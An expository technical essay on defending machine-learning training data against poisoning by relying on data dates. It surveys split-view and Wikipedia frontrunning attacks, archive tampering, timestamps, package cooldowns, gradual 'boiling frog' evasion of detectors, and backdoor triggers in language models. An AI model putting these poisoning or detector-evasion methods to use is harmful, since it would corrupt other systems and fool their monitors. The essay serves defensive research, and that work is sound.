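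To see whether anyone still downloads these old lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also tested the attack offline by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) in a local copy of LAION-400M and keeping the original captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

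Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had actually carried out the attack, but such evidence would be hard to find because website owners often resize and replace pictures. Nine months after the release of LAION-400M, 183 million of its images differed at least slightly from the originals. The researchers looked at a few thousand of the affected domains, and none appeared malicious.

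Split-view poisoning gets a false date only because the developer dates the address instead of the content. An image downloaded in 2026 has a birth date in 2026, even if its caption comes from a list published in 2021. In general, a sample is only as old as its newest part. If an image arrived in period $t_x$ and its caption in period $t_y$, the date of the pair is

$$t = \max(t_x, t_y)$$

With this rule, the attacker's images count as recent, so a limit on earliness covers them again. But a fresh download then contains no old data. A developer who downloaded the images in 2021 and kept the files doesn't have this problem.

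Comments create a smaller version of the same problem. If someone comments in June 2026 under an article from 2019, the comment is seven years newer than the date at the top of the page. Graf and colleagues found that comments generally appear in the page's static HTML, where a crawler can save them together with the article. A developer with earlier copies of the page can date each passage separately, as with Wikipedia's revision history. If $v_i$ is the version saved in period $c_i$, the date of a passage $p$ is

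$$t(p) = \min\{c_i : p \text{ appears in } v_i\}$$

The original article then keeps its 2019 date, if the collector saved it that year, and the comment gets a 2026 date. The two passages also have to go into separate samples, because the comment would make a sample containing both count as new.

### What a hash check costs

A developer who has no old copy can still use old data if somebody published a cryptographic hash of each file before the attack. A cryptographic hash works like a fingerprint. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. If the published hash is $h$ and the developer downloads a file $x'$, the developer keeps it only when

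$$H(x') = h$$

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the datasets, and six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, now come with SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the researchers' paper, came without hashes.

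In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *AI Data Security*, guidance that warns about split-view poisoning and recommends that dataset compilers attach hashes to the raw data.

A hash only helps if it covers the image itself, the download script checks it, and it was computed before an attacker replaced the image. One LAION release had hashes, but they covered the text of the address and caption, so they would have matched any image at that address. FaceScrub and PubFig had suitable hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could check them. If a maintainer publishes a list in 2018 and computes the hashes from a new download in 2023, those hashes can only show that an image hasn't changed since 2023. If an attacker bought one of the listed domains in 2020 and put poison there before the download, the poison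 would have a valid hash.

The main drawback of requiring images to match their original hashes is that it discards legitimate data. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, with 3.3 million images, and tried to download it again in 2023. Of these, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed in some way, and re-encoding an image is enough to change its hash. A developer who required a match would have kept a third of the original dataset.

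A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so using one would keep more of the data. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this doesn't provide much protection.

The 1.8 million changed images aren't evidence of what the web contained in 2018, but the developer can still add them to the data for 2023. The developer would then have 1.1 million samples dated 2018 and 1.8 million dated 2023. Any guarantee would have to allow for poison in the newer group.

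### Deleting old data

A hash check doesn't entirely stop someone who has bought an expired domain. The attacker can no longer replace an image, but can still remove it from the dataset by serving a different file or none. Since a replacement counts as two changes to the training set and a removal as one, the 60-dollar attack on LAION-400M would make about 80,000 changes without a hash check and 40,000 with one. Both are far more than the partition-and-vote defences discussed earlier can certify for photographs.

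Deletion is a weaker attack than insertion because it can't teach a model to respond to a secret trigger phrase that appears nowhere in the remaining data. It can still change the balance of what the model learns. Suppose 40 old articles criticise a company and 200 praise it, and most of the critical ones come from three small websites that have since closed. Someone who buys those domains can remove most of the criticism. Every remaining article is genuine, has the right date and passes its hash check. There is little evidence on how well such attacks work.

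If a developer downloads several years of old data at once, an attacker who started last week could have deleted data from all of those years. In temporal aggregation, every monthly classifier could then be missing part of its training data, and no certificate based on the dates would hold.

With a published list of hashes, a developer can tell that files are missing, but not why. About one in eight of the Conceptual Captions images had disappeared by 2023, and there is no reason to think an attacker was responsible for more than a few of them, if any. The developer can check whether the missing files concern one subject or come from domains that recently changed owners, but can restore them only from a copy made before the deletion.

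### Tampering with the archive

Developers who didn't keep their own copy may turn to a web archive. Patent lawyers, for example, already use archives to establish when someone first described an invention in public. But a web page is a set of instructions for assembling text, pictures and small programs from many addresses. If the archive lets one of those instructions fetch something new, the page can show content newer than its archive date.

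In *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated this in 2017 on the Wayback Machine, the largest web archive. An archived copy of the Reuters front page from 2011 depended on a domain that had since expired. They bought the domain and changed the text and pictures that visitors to the copy saw, then switched the demonstration off. This is a serious failure for a defence based on dates, because someone who started in 2017 could change what a page from 2011 seemed to contain.

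The Wayback Machine's operators added protection against this kind of attack, but problems remained. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) used their own websites to test eight web archives. In seven of them, including the Wayback Machine, a site's owner could change how a copy looked after the archive had saved it. The eighth avoided this by removing all executable code from the pages it stores. Kirchner and colleagues reported the flaws to all eight archives in April 2025, and at least one, Perma.cc, has released fixes.

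The site owners in these tests had to prepare the page before the archive saved it. The page therefore already contained the attacker's work on its recorded date, and a certificate that reaches back to that date covers it. Buying a forgotten domain is worse for the defender because the attacker doesn't have to prepare anything before the page is saved.

Most of these attacks change what a visitor sees without changing the stored files, so a developer can avoid them by reading those files directly. Software for building text datasets from Common Crawl normally does this. A developer who opens archived pages in an automated browser, for example to take screenshots, would be exposed.

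Kirchner and colleagues also showed that a website can recognise an archive's crawler and serve it a special version of a page. This puts false content in the archive but doesn't give it a false date, because content that the crawler received in March did exist in March, even if no human visitor saw it.

The people who run an archive, or anyone who breaks into it, could change the stored files. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) illustrates this with a private archive called Michael's Evil Wayback, which saved a NASA page about carbon dioxide levels in July 2017. By October, the saved copy had different content. In October 2024, attackers broke into the Internet Archive, stole the login details of 31 million accounts and defaced its home page. Kirchner and colleagues, who mention the incident, don't report any change to archived pages.

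Archivists call the property of having stayed the same "fixity", and *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) argues that checking it would help people trust web archives. The check is again a comparison of hashes. It works only if someone other than the archive holds the original hash, since an intruder who can change a page can probably change a hash stored beside it. The hash must also come from the stored record, because all eight archives in the study by Kirchner and colleagues rewrite pages before displaying them. The displayed version therefore won't match the original even when nobody has tampered with it.

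### Proving that data is old

Suppose a developer buys a collection of text in 2026 from a company that says it stopped collecting in 2022. The files match the company's list of hashes, but the company could have written that list last week. A trusted timestamp solves this problem by tying a hash to a date the company can't choose.

Haber and Stornetta described how to do this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The owner of a document sends its hash to a timestamping service, so the document itself stays private. The service then links each request to the one before it. In simplified form, if $h_i$ is the hash in request $i$ and $t_i$ is the time at which it arrived, the new link is

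$$L_i = H(L_{i-1}, h_i, t_i)$$

Each link depends on all the earlier ones. To backdate a document, a dishonest service would have to insert a link earlier in the chain, which would change every later link. Customers who hold copies of those later links would notice that their copies no longer matched.

The internet standard RFC 3161, published in 2001, is simpler. A timestamping authority adds the current time to the hash and signs the result with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature. The standard doesn't require a chain, so users have to trust the authority to keep an accurate clock and protect its key. Anyone who stole the key could sign any date. *Developing a system for securely time-stamping and visualizing the changes* (2018) applies secure timestamps to online news, where publishers often alter articles after they appear.

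A developer can cover a whole collection of files with one timestamp, usually by building a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each file, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, then timestamps that final hash. To prove later that a particular file was in the collection, the developer supplies the other hash from each pair on the path from that file to the final hash, which is about $\log_2 N$ hashes for $N$ files. For a billion files, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. Deletions are also detectable, because removing any file would change the final hash. For training data, each file should include the label and recorded date along with the content, or someone could change those without detection.

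Public logs also protect against a maintainer who gives different people different versions. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying certificate transparency, a system of public lists that lets anyone see which security certificates exist for a website. Maintainers would publish every address, caption and hash in a log. If a hacker broke into the maintainer's systems and changed some captions, the new list would not match the one other developers had received.

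Content credentials are a related standard for photographs, videos and documents. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where the file came from and how it has changed, and the record can include a trusted timestamp. However, most material on the web has no credentials, and they are easy to remove from a file. An attacker can also sign poisoned files. The signature may identify who vouched for a file, but it doesn't show that the file is safe to train on.

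### What a timestamp can and cannot prove

A trusted timestamp proves that some content existed by a certain time. Like a first-seen date, it can't be earlier than the content it covers, so it limits how early an attacker can date poisoned data. If an attack started in June, none of its poison can have a timestamp from May.

Timestamped content may have existed without being public. An attacker could write a million poisoned documents in January, timestamp them all with a single Merkle tree, and keep them on a private disk. In August, the attacker could pick the most useful ones and offer them to a developer as old data, with valid proof that they date from January. The guarantee technically holds, because the attack began in January. But the developer may have assumed that nobody would keep up an attack for that long, when the attacker only had to request one timestamp and wait.

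A developer can avoid false dates by accepting timestamps only from collectors. If a crawler saves a page in January and timestamps its own archive that month, the page must have been online by then. The attacker would then have had to publish the poison eight months ahead, where moderators and other readers could find it, without knowing which documents would be useful.

Timestamps give no comparable limit on an attack's duration. To set one, the developer would need to know that content timestamped in December was new then, but it could have existed earlier. As with first-seen dates, if an archive takes months to find all the pages from a one-day attack, the attack will look months long, even though every timestamp is genuine.

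A photograph of a person holding today's newspaper can't be older than the newspaper. Similarly, a document that includes today's headlines must have reached its present form today. But anyone can paste today's headlines above a paragraph written in March, so the headlines don't prove that the poison in the document is new. To show that a paragraph is new, the developer needs a record of what was online before, complete enough that the paragraph would probably be in it if it had already been online.

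## How long do attacks last, and does delaying the use of new data help?

Even with reliable dates, delaying the use of new data gives lasting protection only if someone finds and removes the poison during the delay. If a developer never trains on data less than six months old, poison posted in March stays out of every model trained through August, but it can enter models trained from September on. Voting among monthly classifiers has a similar weakness, since an attacker who keeps poisoning data long enough ends up controlling most of the votes. These defenses therefore depend on how quickly people discover attacks and how long attackers are willing to continue.

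### Attacks that last minutes

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a bad edit is online when the snapshot reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer undoes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker edits the article just before the snapshot reaches it, leaving volunteers too little time to undo the edit first.

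The attacker needs to know when the snapshot will reach a given article. Several programs work through the articles in a fixed order, taking nearly a day in total, and their speed hardly changes from one snapshot to the next. If the last snapshot began at $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ and reached article $i$ at $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, and the next one begins at $t_0$, the predicted time is

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

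Wikimedia publishes when each snapshot starts, but not when it captures each article. An attacker can predict that time from which edits made it into the last snapshot. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the best estimate of the true time.

A malicious edit fails if it is made after the snapshot, or so early that someone undoes it first. Carlini and colleagues made no malicious edits, but they estimated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these two risks could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles with one attempt at each. Their calculation tends to underestimate what an attacker could do, but it leaves out blocked accounts and limits on editing speed, which would probably stop an attack on that scale.

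Of the 35 other language editions examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of their snapshots is easier to predict.

One round of frontrunning is among the mildest attacks a date-based defence can face. It takes less than a day, and most of the bad edits will be gone by the next snapshot. If each monthly classifier learns only from that month's text, the poison affects only one vote. The attack does much more damage to a developer who trains a single model on one snapshot.

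### Holding data back

Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by copying its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit online for most of the day. They calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles if the snapshot takes 24 hours and finding a bad edit takes 2.5 hours, the average on English Wikipedia.

The more thorough remedy is to take the snapshot, hold it for a while, and correct it before release using whatever trusted moderators have undone in the meantime. If finding a bad edit takes time $\Delta$, the holding period $T$ has to satisfy

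$$T > \Delta$$

Lengthening the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits undone in time to be kept out of the snapshot from 50% to 90%.

The average lifetime of a bad edit is a poor basis for choosing $T$. Half of bad edits are removed within five minutes, but some last long enough to raise the average to 2.5 hours, and about a tenth survive for more than a day. An attacker can also choose to edit articles with little activity or languages with few moderators, where $\Delta$ is larger than in the encyclopedia as a whole.

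The figures also leave out edits that nobody noticed, which matter most here. Carlini and colleagues found bad edits by looking for comments in which a later editor mentioned undoing something, so the 90% is a share of the vandalism that someone eventually caught. No holding period helps against changes that look fine to a human reviewer and affect only what a machine learns, which they warn an attacker could make.

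If review during the delay removes most of the poison but not all of it, the defense again depends on how many bad edits an attacker can make. If one bad edit in ten survives a day of review, an attacker who wants 250 of them in the snapshot needs about 2,500 attempts, compared with 500 for a five-minute window. Moderators would probably notice 2,500 bad edits faster than they notice one, but this is a guess about effort, and limiting the time was supposed to avoid such guesses.

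Carlini and colleagues would accept later changes to a held snapshot only from trusted moderators. If anyone could have text removed, an attacker could use the review to delete good material from data that already has an old date.

Most of the web has no moderators. If attackers put poison on a website they own, nobody will remove it, and waiting a month to use the data helps only if someone looks for the poison during that month. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about Common Crawl, which has no trusted reviewer and no clean copy to compare it with.

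### Waiting periods for new software

Programmers have started to use delay to defend against a related attack, and there is much better evidence on how well it works there. Most software relies on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in public collections such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automatic tools will install it on thousands of machines. Programmers can set a waiting period, or "cooldown", so that these tools ignore any version younger than, say, a week.

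*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks of this kind from 2018 to 2026, with 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, never for more than two and a half days. Waiting one day would have kept out 36 of the 41, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. A smaller review by William Woodruff, described in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), is a little less favourable to waiting, with eight of its ten attacks having a window of less than a week.

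Two attacks on PyPI in 2026 each lasted less than four hours. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first warning about a malicious version of litellm, a popular package, came 1 hour and 19 minutes after its upload. PyPI blocked it after 2 hours and 32 minutes, by which time people and automatic systems had downloaded it more than 119,000 times. The second package, telnyx, was online for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI now recommends waiting periods and gives three days as an example. PyPI (2025) dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but these times are measured from the report, not from the upload.

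Few projects delay updates yet. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates automatically. Of these, 135 had adopted its waiting period within ten months of that feature's release in July 2025. Seven days was the most common choice. Another update tool, Renovate, introduced a delay in 2019, but its original purpose was to avoid packages that might be withdrawn. npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break any project that had already switched to it.

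Waiting to install a new version works partly because other people install it first, get hacked and raise the alarm. PyPI received 13 reports about litellm from worried users. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that this is the only reason waiting works. If everyone waited a week, the attack might come to light a week later. But PyPI also works with security researchers who regularly scan packages and can find malware before anyone is hacked.

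The objection is more serious for training data. The litellm malware ran and stole passwords as soon as someone installed it, which people tend to notice. A poisoned web page has no effect until somebody trains a model on it, and even then a good backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary tests. If every developer waited six months, nobody would have an early model in which to discover the problem. Scanning is also harder when the harmful part is a pattern spread over 250 ordinary-looking documents instead of a program that contacts an unknown server.

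Problems in software can go unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole login details for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Accidental flaws last even longer. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months, almost six years, between the first release of a vulnerable version and the publication of the vulnerability. Nothing visibly goes wrong while these flaws are there. Poisoned training data is probably more like them than like the malware that PyPI removes in an afternoon, though there seem to be no measurements of how long poisoned data takes to find.

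Waiting also delays security fixes, which people need at once, so Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for them. Developers of spam filters face a similar dilemma. The newest messages are the most likely to show what spammers are doing now, but if the developer makes an exception to let some in early, an attacker can try to get poisoned messages through it.

### Gradual poisoning

An attacker who has time can also use it to avoid detection. The classic demonstration used a detector that monitored traffic on Abilene, a large American research network. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data. It raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit those patterns. The attacker wanted to flood a target with traffic later (a denial-of-service attack) without setting off the alarm.

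*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) simulates an attacker who controls one entry point to the network and adds junk traffic along the route of the planned attack. The detector then learns that traffic on this route varies a lot. It missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data, and 24% after one week in which the junk raised traffic on the affected links by 10% on average.

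Spreading the poison over several weeks worked better. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the current detector flags as abnormal. A small amount of junk gets past it and becomes part of the next detector's model of normal traffic, so the attacker can add more junk the next week. With weekly increases of only 5%, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks. The researchers called this the "boiling frog" strategy.

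Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) followed this up in *Antidote* with a fuller study and a defence. They replaced the method for finding the main patterns with one from robust statistics that gives extreme values less influence, and the poison then had little effect.

Gradual poisoning doesn't always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tried it on detectors that monitor industrial equipment using autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal signals. The poison moved in small steps from the normal signal towards the one the attacker wanted the detector to accept. Larger attacks failed because at some point either the poison set off an alarm or the detector began to raise alarms on clean data.

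Three weeks is short for temporal aggregation, whose certificates on news headlines reached six months or more. However, the weekly cleaning on Abilene would weaken such a certificate. When last week's detector decides which of this week's data to keep, a poisoned detector can keep influencing the training data after the attacker has stopped. A developer who wants a guarantee about duration has to clean the data with a fixed rule or a filter trained before the attack.

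### Years of preparation

The XZ Utils backdoor had the longest well-documented preparation of any attack of this type. XZ Utils is compression software found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in late 2021 and slowly won its maintainer's trust. In February 2024 this person hid a backdoor in version 5.6.0, and then in 5.6.1. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins had become slightly slower, investigated, and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024.

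This attack targeted software, not training data, and there is no sign that it affected any model. It does show that an attacker may be willing to work for more than two years towards one goal, and that the preparation can last much longer than the poison itself. The malicious version was public for only about five weeks, so a seven-day waiting period would not have kept it out, but a two-month one would have.

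Suppose an attacker did the same to a spam filter, labelling messages honestly for two years to build a good reputation and then adding poison for one month. Under the certificate, the attack lasted one month rather than 25, even though the honest labels also came from the attacker. This is because the certificate compares the collected data with any clean dataset within the limit, and the developer can count the honest labels as part of the clean data. The reputation helps the attacker get past reviewers today, but it doesn't put poison into data that the developer stored two years ago.

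Delaying the use of new data does not protect against an attacker who posts the poison early and waits. Someone who knows that a developer holds data back for six months can post the poison seven months before training. This costs little money, although it gives other people more time to find the poison.

### Campaigns that don't stop

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says the network launched in April 2022. In its March 2025 report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global "News" Network Has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools Worldwide with Russian Propaganda*, NewsGuard reported that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect that the intended audience is search engines and AI systems.

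The Pravda network's effect on models is disputed. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots with different questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% mentioned a Pravda site, mostly with a warning. The researchers think chatbots cite the network mainly when few better sources cover the subject.

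The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Neither test shows that the articles changed a model through its training data, because chatbots can also search the web while answering. Some of the answers in NewsGuard's test linked directly to Pravda articles, which suggests that the chatbots found them by searching, and dates on training data can't prevent that.

If the articles do get into training data, a defence that assumes a limit on their number is hopeless, and so is one that assumes a limit on duration. By December 2026 the campaign's earliness was 57 months. Certifying a prediction against that would take at least 114 monthly classifiers, the oldest of them more than nine years old. The simplest defence, using only text that a crawler saved before April 2022, still works because that text contains nothing from the network, however much the network has published since.

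The network kept publishing after VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, described it publicly in February 2024. But its discovery gave developers a list of addresses they can remove from their data, including data they collected earlier. The list goes out of date when the network opens new sites, and it doesn't cover other people's pages that repeat the same claims.

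### How often can an attacker strike?

Hu and Duan, whose work on continual learning came up earlier, worked out when a model can recover from poisoned tasks. In the methods they study, the parameters after task $t$ are

$$w_t = \arg\min_{w} \left\{ \mathcal{L}_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w - w_{t-1}\|_{H_t}^2 \right\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t(w)$ is the average error on the current task and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the previous parameters. The defender chooses the matrix $H_t$, which sets how strong the penalty is in each direction. An infinite penalty means ignoring the task.

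The answer depends on how many of the $T$ tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether they push the data consistently in one direction (a "shift") or average out to zero.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of the changes | Consistent shift? | Can a method of this type guarantee recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Yes | No |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No |
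| A fixed share | Limited | No | Yes, in the case they analyse |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes |

Recovery again means that the model's error approaches the lowest achievable. Changes are "unlimited" if their permitted size grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

According to the negative results, some learning problems have no choice of $H_t$ that guarantees recovery, even if the clean tasks all come from the same distribution. With a steady shift in a fixed share of the tasks, the defender can't tell the poison from a real change in the data. A penalty strong enough to block the attacker also stops the model from learning what it should.

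For a fixed number $K$ of poisoned tasks, the defence that rejects suspicious updates brings the error down to the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon\, T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of rejecting clean tasks by mistake at some point. If $K$ doubles, the model needs four times as many tasks to reach the same bound. If the attacker poisons a constant share $c$ of all tasks, then $K = cT$ and the bound becomes $c^2 T/\epsilon$, which grows with time and promises nothing.

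The proof needs strong assumptions, none of which holds exactly for a spam filter. The correct answers must follow the same linear rule in every task, apart from random noise. The attacker can change the labels but not the inputs. Every feature the model has to learn must keep appearing in a fixed share of the tasks, and the defender must know how noisy the data is.

Hu and Duan also ran tests in which the assumptions don't strictly hold. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, into 100 tasks and poisoned ten at random. They trained only the last layer of a pretrained image network. The defence flagged all ten poisoned tasks, and accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. It also flagged every attack on a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. But a test with ten poisoned tasks out of 100 can't distinguish an attacker who stops after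 ten from one who would keep poisoning the same share of tasks indefinitely.

The negative results don't apply to temporal aggregation, because it keeps separate models and retires the old ones. If an attacker poisons every tenth month forever and each classifier learns from one month, at most three of the 24 voting classifiers are affected at any time. But the classifiers don't become more accurate over the years the way Hu and Duan's model does, because each one is trained from scratch on a single month of data.

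### Tracing poison after discovery

If someone notices a poisoned model behaving strangely, the attack remains useful until the developer has found the cause and replaced the model. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for finding the cause. It starts from one observed failure, such as a misclassified stop sign, and looks for the training samples responsible.

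The method groups the training samples by their effect on the model's parameters. It then removes a group's influence from the model, using a quick approximation instead of retraining from scratch, and checks whether the failure persists. If it does, those samples did not cause the failure, and the method sets them aside. It divides the remaining samples into smaller groups and repeats the test until only those that contribute to the failure are left.

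Shan and colleagues tested this method on six kinds of poisoning attack against image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the samples it identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples. It also remained effective against four countermeasures designed to mislead it.

If tracing worked equally well on the language models of Souly and colleagues, it would leave about eight of 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. An attacker would need around 7,800 documents to have 250 left after tracing. This comparison is rough because the two settings are very different, and the tests of tracing did not include large language models, whose training sets are thousands of times larger. Tracing also requires the original training data and a known failure to start from. If an attacker has planted two backdoors and someone discovers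 one, tracing will find only the samples behind that one.

Dated samples make a trace more useful, because the oldest poisoned sample shows roughly when the attack began. Temporal aggregation can help estimate the attack's dates without tracing. Suppose each month's classifier learns from the latest three months of data, and a newly discovered trigger phrase works on the classifiers from March to July but not on earlier or later ones. The poison then probably dates from March to May.

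A developer could put the February classifier back into service the same day, remove the samples found by the trace, and retrain the affected classifiers on the remaining data. Because a trace can miss a few samples, going back a month or two further than the oldest one it finds would be sensible.

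## Can the method protect large language models?

A developer can protect a large language model against recent attacks by keeping an older copy of it. If an attack began in March, a model stored in February is unaffected, whatever kind of model it is. Wang and Feizi's voting method is harder to apply because language models generate text instead of choosing from a short list of labels, few developers can afford to train a large one from scratch every month, and answering with 24 models takes about 24 times as much computation as answering with one.

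### Voting on text

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Several models can therefore vote on the next token much as they would vote on the category of a headline. But each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker changes the third token, the models continue a different sentence, so the certificates for the later tokens no longer apply.

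Ghitu and Wicker solve this by making the models settle each token by vote before any of them moves on to the next. If an attack is too small to change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text as it would have without the attack, and so on through the answer. The first $L$ tokens are then safe from any attack that is too small to change the least secure of them. If $r_i$ is the certificate for token $i$, the certificate for the whole passage is

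$$r_{1:L} = \min_{1 \le i \le L} r_i$$

The same argument works when certificates are measured in months. If one token's certificate covers two months and all the others cover six, the passage's certificate covers two months.

Long answers therefore tend to have weak certificates. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 20 copies of a model with about a billion parameters, each on a different part of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. On average, they could certify the first 6.1 tokens of an answer against one changed sample, but only the first 0.5 against nine changed samples. They did not divide the data by date, but if they had and the votes had been similar, a guarantee against one poisoned month would have covered roughly the first four or five words.

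Many changes to a model's wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify a weaker guarantee that an attacker can't make the models give a particular harmful answer. These guarantees covered about 21 tokens on average against an attacker who changes one sample, and 9 tokens against one who changes nine samples.

Voting may also help where no certificate applies. In one test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make the model mention Tesla. The poisoning raised the rate of Tesla mentions by 49 percentage points in a single model and by 6 points when 20 models voted. The poison had probably reached all 20 models, so the certificates can't explain the difference. But each of the 20 trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model, so they may have learned less of everything, including the backdoor.

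### Averaging probabilities

TiMoE, by Faro and colleagues, is the published design closest to temporal aggregation for language models. They built it to keep a model's answers consistent with the date of the question, not for security. They split 100 billion tokens of web text into six two-year slices, from 2013–2014 to 2023–2024, and trained a 480-million-parameter model from scratch on each. For a question about 2018, TiMoE ignores the models trained on later slices. A defender could use the same method to ignore every model trained on data from after an attack began.

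TiMoE combines the remaining models by averaging their probabilities for the next token. If model $j$ gives token $a$ the probability $p_j(a)$ and has weight $w_j$, the result is

$$P(a) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(a), \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

On eight general tests, the best versions averaged 0.496, compared with 0.525 for one model trained on all the text. Models trained on a single slice averaged 0.478, so combining them recovered less than half of the performance lost by dividing the data.

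An average is easier to attack than a vote because a poisoned model can be far more confident than a clean one. Suppose five models with equal weights complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and the attacker controls the newest:

| | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four older models | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The poisoned model | 0 | 1 |
| Average probability | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Votes | 4 | 1 |

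Canberra wins the vote by 4 to 1, but Sydney has the higher average. The number of models that choose Canberra therefore doesn't guarantee that it has the higher average.

Averaging can still have a certificate if the clean models are confident enough. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, so one poisoned model can add at most 1 to a rival's total. If an attacker controls $m$ models, token $a$ stays ahead of a rival $b$ as long as

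$$\sum_{j \text{ clean}} \big(p_j(a) - p_j(b)\big) > m$$

In the example, the sum is $4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$, which is too small for $m = 1$. If the older models had given Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.20, the sum would have been 2, which is enough. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) uses the fact that probabilities are bounded to certify answers based on retrieved documents, some of which may be malicious. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities would remove this protection, because a single model could rule out any token by giving it a probability near zero.

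Two versions of TiMoE use a small network, called a router, to choose how much weight each model gets. Faro and colleagues trained the router on text from all the periods, so poison from 2024 could train it to give the older models almost no weight. Equal weights avoid this problem, and in these tests they barely lowered the average score, which was 0.493.

### The cost of training and running the models

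One month of web text is enough to train a small language model. Each monthly part of Li and colleagues' Common Crawl dataset contains 100 to 500 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would suit models with 5 to 25 billion parameters. The largest models train on many trillions of tokens, so a model limited to one month of data would be much less capable.

Training also takes a lot of computation. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, was trained on about 100 billion tokens, and took about 2,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 processor. Since computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as many tokens, would take about 200,000 hours. Temporal aggregation would need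 a new model every month.

The older DatedGPT models are not much worse at general tasks. After fine-tuning, the 2013 model averaged 39.4% on seven tests and the 2024 model averaged 41.8%. These tests mostly measure general reasoning and lasting knowledge, so they don't show the loss on newer text described earlier. If all twelve models agreed on a token, they could certify it against an attack that began up to six years ago.

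The cost of running many models falls if they share most of their layers. In a second version of their 500-model system, Ghitu and Wicker kept the first 13 of the model's 16 layers identical in every copy and fine-tuned only the last three. The computer then has to run the shared layers only once. This made answers about six times faster, but accuracy in choosing the right software tool fell from 67% to 54%, and the median certificate fell from 249 changed samples to 163. For 24 models of this design, the computation per token would be

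$$\frac{13 + 24 \times 3}{16} \approx 5.3$$

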